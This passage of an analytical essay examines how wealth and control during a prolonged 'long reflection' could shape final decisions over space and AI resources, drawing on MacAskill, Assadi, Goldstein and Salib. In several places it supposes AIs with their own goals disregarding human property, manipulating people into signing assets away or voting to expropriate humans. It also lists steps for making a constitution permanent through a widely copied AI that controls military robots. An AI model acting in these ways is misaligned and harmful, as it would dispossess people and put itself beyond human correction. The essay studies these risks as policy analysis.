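Nearly everything of value on Earth is under somebody's control, but nearly all the resources of space are unclaimed. Suppose A owns 60 of the 100 units of wealth on Earth, and space contains another 100,000 units. If a treaty keeps those units unclaimed until the final decision, A will enter that decision owning 0.06% of what is at stake.

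This depends on people obeying the treaty. MacAskill expects the rule in practice to be "seizers keepers", where whichever country or company grabs the resources first keeps them indefinitely. If the treaty breaks down and A has the rockets, it matters little that A never had legal title to an asteroid. Someone must also enforce the ban, and a government that can stop everyone else from reaching an asteroid can probably reach it first. Controlling access could therefore give A almost as much power as owning the asteroid.

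### Whether today's property would last

Some AI investors expect their shares to make them owners of planets or even galaxies. Sceptics find this absurd. A title deed has value only while someone powerful enforces it, as Hale pointed out about the police at the factory gate. A superintelligent AI with its own goals might respect human titles no more than the Spanish respected the Aztecs' ownership of their gold. If there were many such AIs, they might respect one another's property to avoid war but still not respect people's. An AI that obeyed the letter of the law could persuade people to sign everything away. Even an AI that cared deeply about humanity might see no reason to preserve whatever division of wealth happened to exist when it took charge.

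Assadi (2026), in *The case for AI property rights*, argues that human property could survive if AIs had property too. He compares humans to Alaskans, whom the other 49 states could strip of their rights by amending the Constitution, then divide up about $1 trillion of their property. He thinks the other states don't do this mainly because everyone else would then wonder who was next and stop working and investing. When the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories after 1917, industrial output fell by about 80%, according to figures he gives in episode 48 of the podcast AXRP. AIs that owned things and relied on markets would have the same reason to leave human property alone, even if humans no longer did any useful work.

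The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, objected that the AIs could draw a clear line between those who produce something and those who produce nothing. If there were three kinds of AI and the weakest still did useful work, it could vote to expropriate humans without fearing for itself. Assadi replied that newer AIs will eventually make the weakest kind obsolete too, and it will then need the rule that protects idle owners. He recognised that AIs might expect to avoid obsolescence through constant upgrades, but asked why humans couldn't be upgraded too. Filan answered that engineers can inspect and alter an AI's workings much more easily than a human brain, which seems right. An AI that expected to be upgraded forever would have little reason to protect retired humans.

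Assadi accepts that his argument fails if a single AI suddenly overtakes everyone, or if AIs can coordinate perfectly. He puts the chance of an explosion in AI capabilities driven by software alone at only 5% to 10%, but this is a personal estimate based on very noisy data. He also works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI labs. His historical cases support the condition about speed. The British let some Indian royal houses keep their lands, but European settlers in Tasmania took everything from a people who had far less advanced technology and shared no legal system with them.

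Even if Assadi is right, people would be protected only from total confiscation and could still become poorer relative to AIs. Suppose humans own 100 units and AIs own 1. If human wealth grows by 3% a year and AI wealth by 10%, the AIs catch up in about 70 years. Humans would have a smaller share of total wealth, though the richest human families could still be as far ahead of the poorest as before. What people own would also change, because under Assadi's proposal they could own land, data centres and ordinary companies, but not the AIs themselves. Shareholders who had counted on owning AI labour would lose that claim, as slaveowners did, although an AI might choose to repay the cost of its training.

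Control over AI may last longer than legal title. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how a dominant government could make a constitution permanent:

1. It trains an AI to understand the constitution and want to enforce it.
2. It gives that AI authority over the police and military robots.
3. It stores copies in many places, so nobody can destroy them all.
4. It regularly reloads the original to check that later versions have not drifted from its goals.

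MacAskill adds that leaders could live indefinitely or design successors who share their values. Space could also favour defenders. If nobody could conquer a star system that someone already held, its first owners could keep it indefinitely, according to Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*. People might trade some star systems, but the starting distribution would strongly influence the final one.

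Over very long periods, even a small advantage in growth becomes enormous. If a fortune grows 0.1% a year faster than everyone else's, its size relative to theirs increases about 1.6-fold over 500 years and about 22,000-fold over 10,000 years. Nobody can predict returns over such a period, but it is more plausible that holdings would persist through a few centuries of stable government than through a sudden AI takeover, which the long reflection assumes humanity has already avoided.

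### How much wealth would count at the end

A final decision need not weigh people by their wealth. If everyone has one vote, a billionaire's vote counts as much as a cleaner's, though the billionaire can spend far more on persuading others.

AI could weaken even that equality. Goldstein and Salib note that if every AI could vote, whoever bought the most computing power could create the most voters. If one person in an electorate of 1,000 pays for 2,000 AIs that share his opinions, he controls two-thirds of the votes, even though the rule treats every voter alike. If parents or governments can design the values of new people, whoever controls reproduction also controls the electorate. Goldstein and Salib suggest denying votes to AIs that only do what a particular human wants, and capping the combined vote of all other AIs.

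Under a grand bargain, the weights would matter even more. A group with 1% of the population and 40% of the wealth would want a division based on wealth, since its threat to walk away is stronger than other people's. The idea of a bargain doesn't rule out such a division.

The rule people start with may be hard to change later. MacAskill observes that researchers have known for decades about better voting methods than plurality rule, yet almost no major institution has adopted them. He thinks this is because changing how people decide changes who has power. So if a long reflection left the final procedure open, it would probably end up using one that suited whoever was strongest by then. Holdings would then probably count for a lot, but only because nobody had fixed a better rule in advance.

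### What could break the link

Goldstein and Salib point out that Rockefeller and Carnegie had huge early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. They argue that trade moves resources to the people who can use them best, whoever had them first. This is a good reply to the worry that space resources will sit idle, but a weaker one to the worry about concentrated wealth, because an owner who sells an asteroid to a better miner still has the money.

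MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse worry that there might be little trade in the far future. If two groups want as much of a fixed stock of resources as possible and don't care when they get it, any gain for one is a loss for the other. Goldstein and Salib reply that the groups can still specialise and invent better uses for what they have. But both can gain without becoming much more equal. If one group has 80 units and the other has 20, and a joint project creates 10 more that they split evenly, the first group still has 77% of the total.

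Democracy is a more promising way to break the link. In a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, which Goldstein and Salib adopt, the rich fear a revolt and promise to share their wealth. The poor don't trust the promise, because the rich could break it once the danger of revolt has passed. If the rich give them the vote, the poor can keep redistributing wealth after that. Goldstein and Salib add that if one company owned all the AI labour in a democracy, voters could easily tax or expropriate it.

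AI might remove the fear of revolt that gave the rich a reason to share power. Goldstein and Salib answer that new technology may instead give ordinary citizens more dangerous weapons, and that AI soldiers may have interests of their own. Both are possible, but a long reflection could hardly rely on either, since it requires a world in which small groups can't cause catastrophes. MacAskill also wants a viatopia to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn its structures, which would protect whoever is rich during the reflection as well as good deliberation.

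The reflection itself might persuade owners, after a century of argument, that they should give most of their wealth away. MacAskill fears that people will avoid moral arguments that threaten their preferences, and Goldstein and Salib reply that people who shut themselves off fall behind. That is plausible in a competitive world, but a rich family in a long reflection could ignore its critics for centuries and lose very little.

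### Whether deciding now would be fairer

A decision made now would also favour people who are powerful today. If governments met next year to divide the solar system, the US, China and a few companies would have far more influence than Azerbaijan. This is the strongest reply to the ratification argument, because if deciding now and waiting are both biased, proving that waiting is biased doesn't prove that it is worse.

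A simple calculation can compare them. Suppose the richest tenth of people own a share *s* of all holdings, and λ measures how much holdings count in the decision, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (nothing else counts). Their combined weight is

λ*s* + (1 − λ) × 10%.

| Procedure | Richest tenth's share of holdings | λ | Richest tenth's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide now | 60% | 0.5 | 35% |
| Wait, with the same procedure | 80% | 0.5 | 45% |
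| Wait, with a more equal procedure | 80% | 0.2 | 24% |
| Wait, with redistribution | 40% | 0.5 | 25% |

If the rich pull ahead during the wait, as in the second and third rows, waiting is less biased only if λ falls below about 0.36. The example is invented, but it shows that the bias from waiting depends both on how inequality changes and on whether wealth will matter more or less in the final decision than it does today.

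Waiting has other advantages that the calculation leaves out. People not yet born have no vote now, and neither do AI systems that may deserve one. A bad decision to wait for 20 years also does less damage than a bad division that lasts forever, as long as the wait ends. But some decisions are less biased when people make them early. A company that does not know whether it will dominate the space economy may accept a sharing rule that it would fight once it was dominant. MacAskill thinks a clause in a new space law requiring international agreement before anyone claims resources outside the solar system would probably meet little resistance, because officials regard the matter as remote.

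This suggests deciding early how to share power and proceeds, and leaving open what to do with the resources. Even an early agreement would have some bias, because governments with large space programmes can already guess that they would do well without a sharing rule. But they know less now about who will win than they will in 30 years.

### Ways to wait without ratifying

Each of the following designs attacks a different part of the argument, and each needs the cooperation of people who could lose from it.

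| Design | Who could block it at the start | Who could undermine it later |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments that expire | Anyone who gains from a permanent rule | Anyone who prefers what happens after expiry |
| Shares reserved for people now excluded | Countries and companies able to reach space | The trustees, or governments that take over the fund |
| Redistribution during the wait | Legislators with a veto, and owners who can move their capital | A later government that no longer needs the voters |
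| Equal votes in the final decision | Governments that would lose influence in a worldwide vote | Anyone who can create voters or ignore the result |
| A fallback that incumbents dislike | The incumbents, if the agreement needs their consent | Anyone strong enough to ignore the fallback |

Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. MacAskill's modern example of a temporary commitment is Intelsat, the first global communications satellite network. Countries set it up under interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones five years later, and brought them into force four years after that. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the US to join. For AI, he suggests that a law might expire after a set amount of computation rather than a number of years, since a lot could happen in one year.

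An expiry date helps only if the fallback is acceptable. Suppose a ban on mining asteroids lapses after 20 years unless every major power renews it. The country with the best rockets can refuse to renew it and start mining the day after it lapses. If the expiring law instead gave that country exclusive mining rights, expiry would weaken its position, because it would need others' consent to keep them.

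Governments could reserve part of the wealth from space or AI for people who have no say today, such as future generations and people who have never heard of AI. Goldstein and Salib oppose both collective ownership and equal division of space resources. They argue that common property gives people little reason to invest, and that equal division would create tiny plots that are costly to combine. They prefer medium-sized private claims, even if those go to whoever seizes them ("seizers keepers").

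Their objection to dividing the asteroids does not apply to dividing the money raised from mining claims. An international body could auction a claim to one company for $100 billion and put $40 billion in a fund for people now excluded. The company would still have a private claim and a reason to use it well. Goldstein and Salib themselves rely on the theorem that, in ideal markets, governments can choose who starts with what and still let trade allocate resources efficiently. The fund would be harder to protect than the claim, because its beneficiaries could not yet sue or vote. Governments might also spend the money on their own citizens in an emergency.

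Taxes during the long reflection could stop holdings from growing more unequal, which would make the final procedure matter less. "Gradual Disempowerment" doubts that such taxes would keep ordinary people in charge, because a state that lives on taxes from AI profits and no longer needs its citizens' work has little reason to represent them. Goldstein and Salib reply that comparing such a state to an oil state is misleading, because a Gulf monarchy owns its oil and sells it abroad, while a government that taxes private AI companies needs its citizens to pay.

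But if only a few citizens own the AI, the government needs taxes only from those few. Goldstein and Salib recognise that ownership may matter, and they rely on elections to make leaders answer to everyone else. That may work within a democracy, but it doesn't help people abroad, since voters in Azerbaijan can't tax a company in California. Bostrom's plan for open investment in AI companies would limit taxation further, because investors would be promised that governments would not impose special taxes.

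Governments could agree now that everyone will have one vote in the final decision, and define who counts as a voter before anyone can manufacture voters. That promise would be hard to enforce a century later. The technology that could preserve a dictatorship might help, because countries could train an AI to enforce the voting rule and give it control of their military robots. But this would make the rule one of the permanent commitments that MacAskill warns against. It would also be dangerous if the founders had left someone out, such as AIs that deserved votes. A rule that a large majority could amend would be safer but easier to corrupt.

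Suppose an incumbent, A, and another party, B, could produce 100 units from space by working together. If the talks fail, A can seize enough to produce 50 and B only 10. Under Nash's solution, they agree on 70 for A and 30 for B. If a treaty instead sets an equal division worth 30 to each as the fallback, they agree on 50 each. The treaty reduces A's reward for stalling without dictating how the talks must end.

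A legal fallback works only if A believes it will be enforced. If A can break the treaty and seize the asteroids anyway, its real fallback is still 50 and the bargain goes back to 70 and 30. Plan A tries to solve a similar problem between the US and China by putting data centres where the rival could seize them. A space treaty might require each power to keep essential fuel depots or launch sites in other countries, so that breaking the agreement would cause it to lose the means to reach the asteroids. The strongest power could refuse to sign, but it is more likely to accept while it still fears that someone else will reach the asteroids first.
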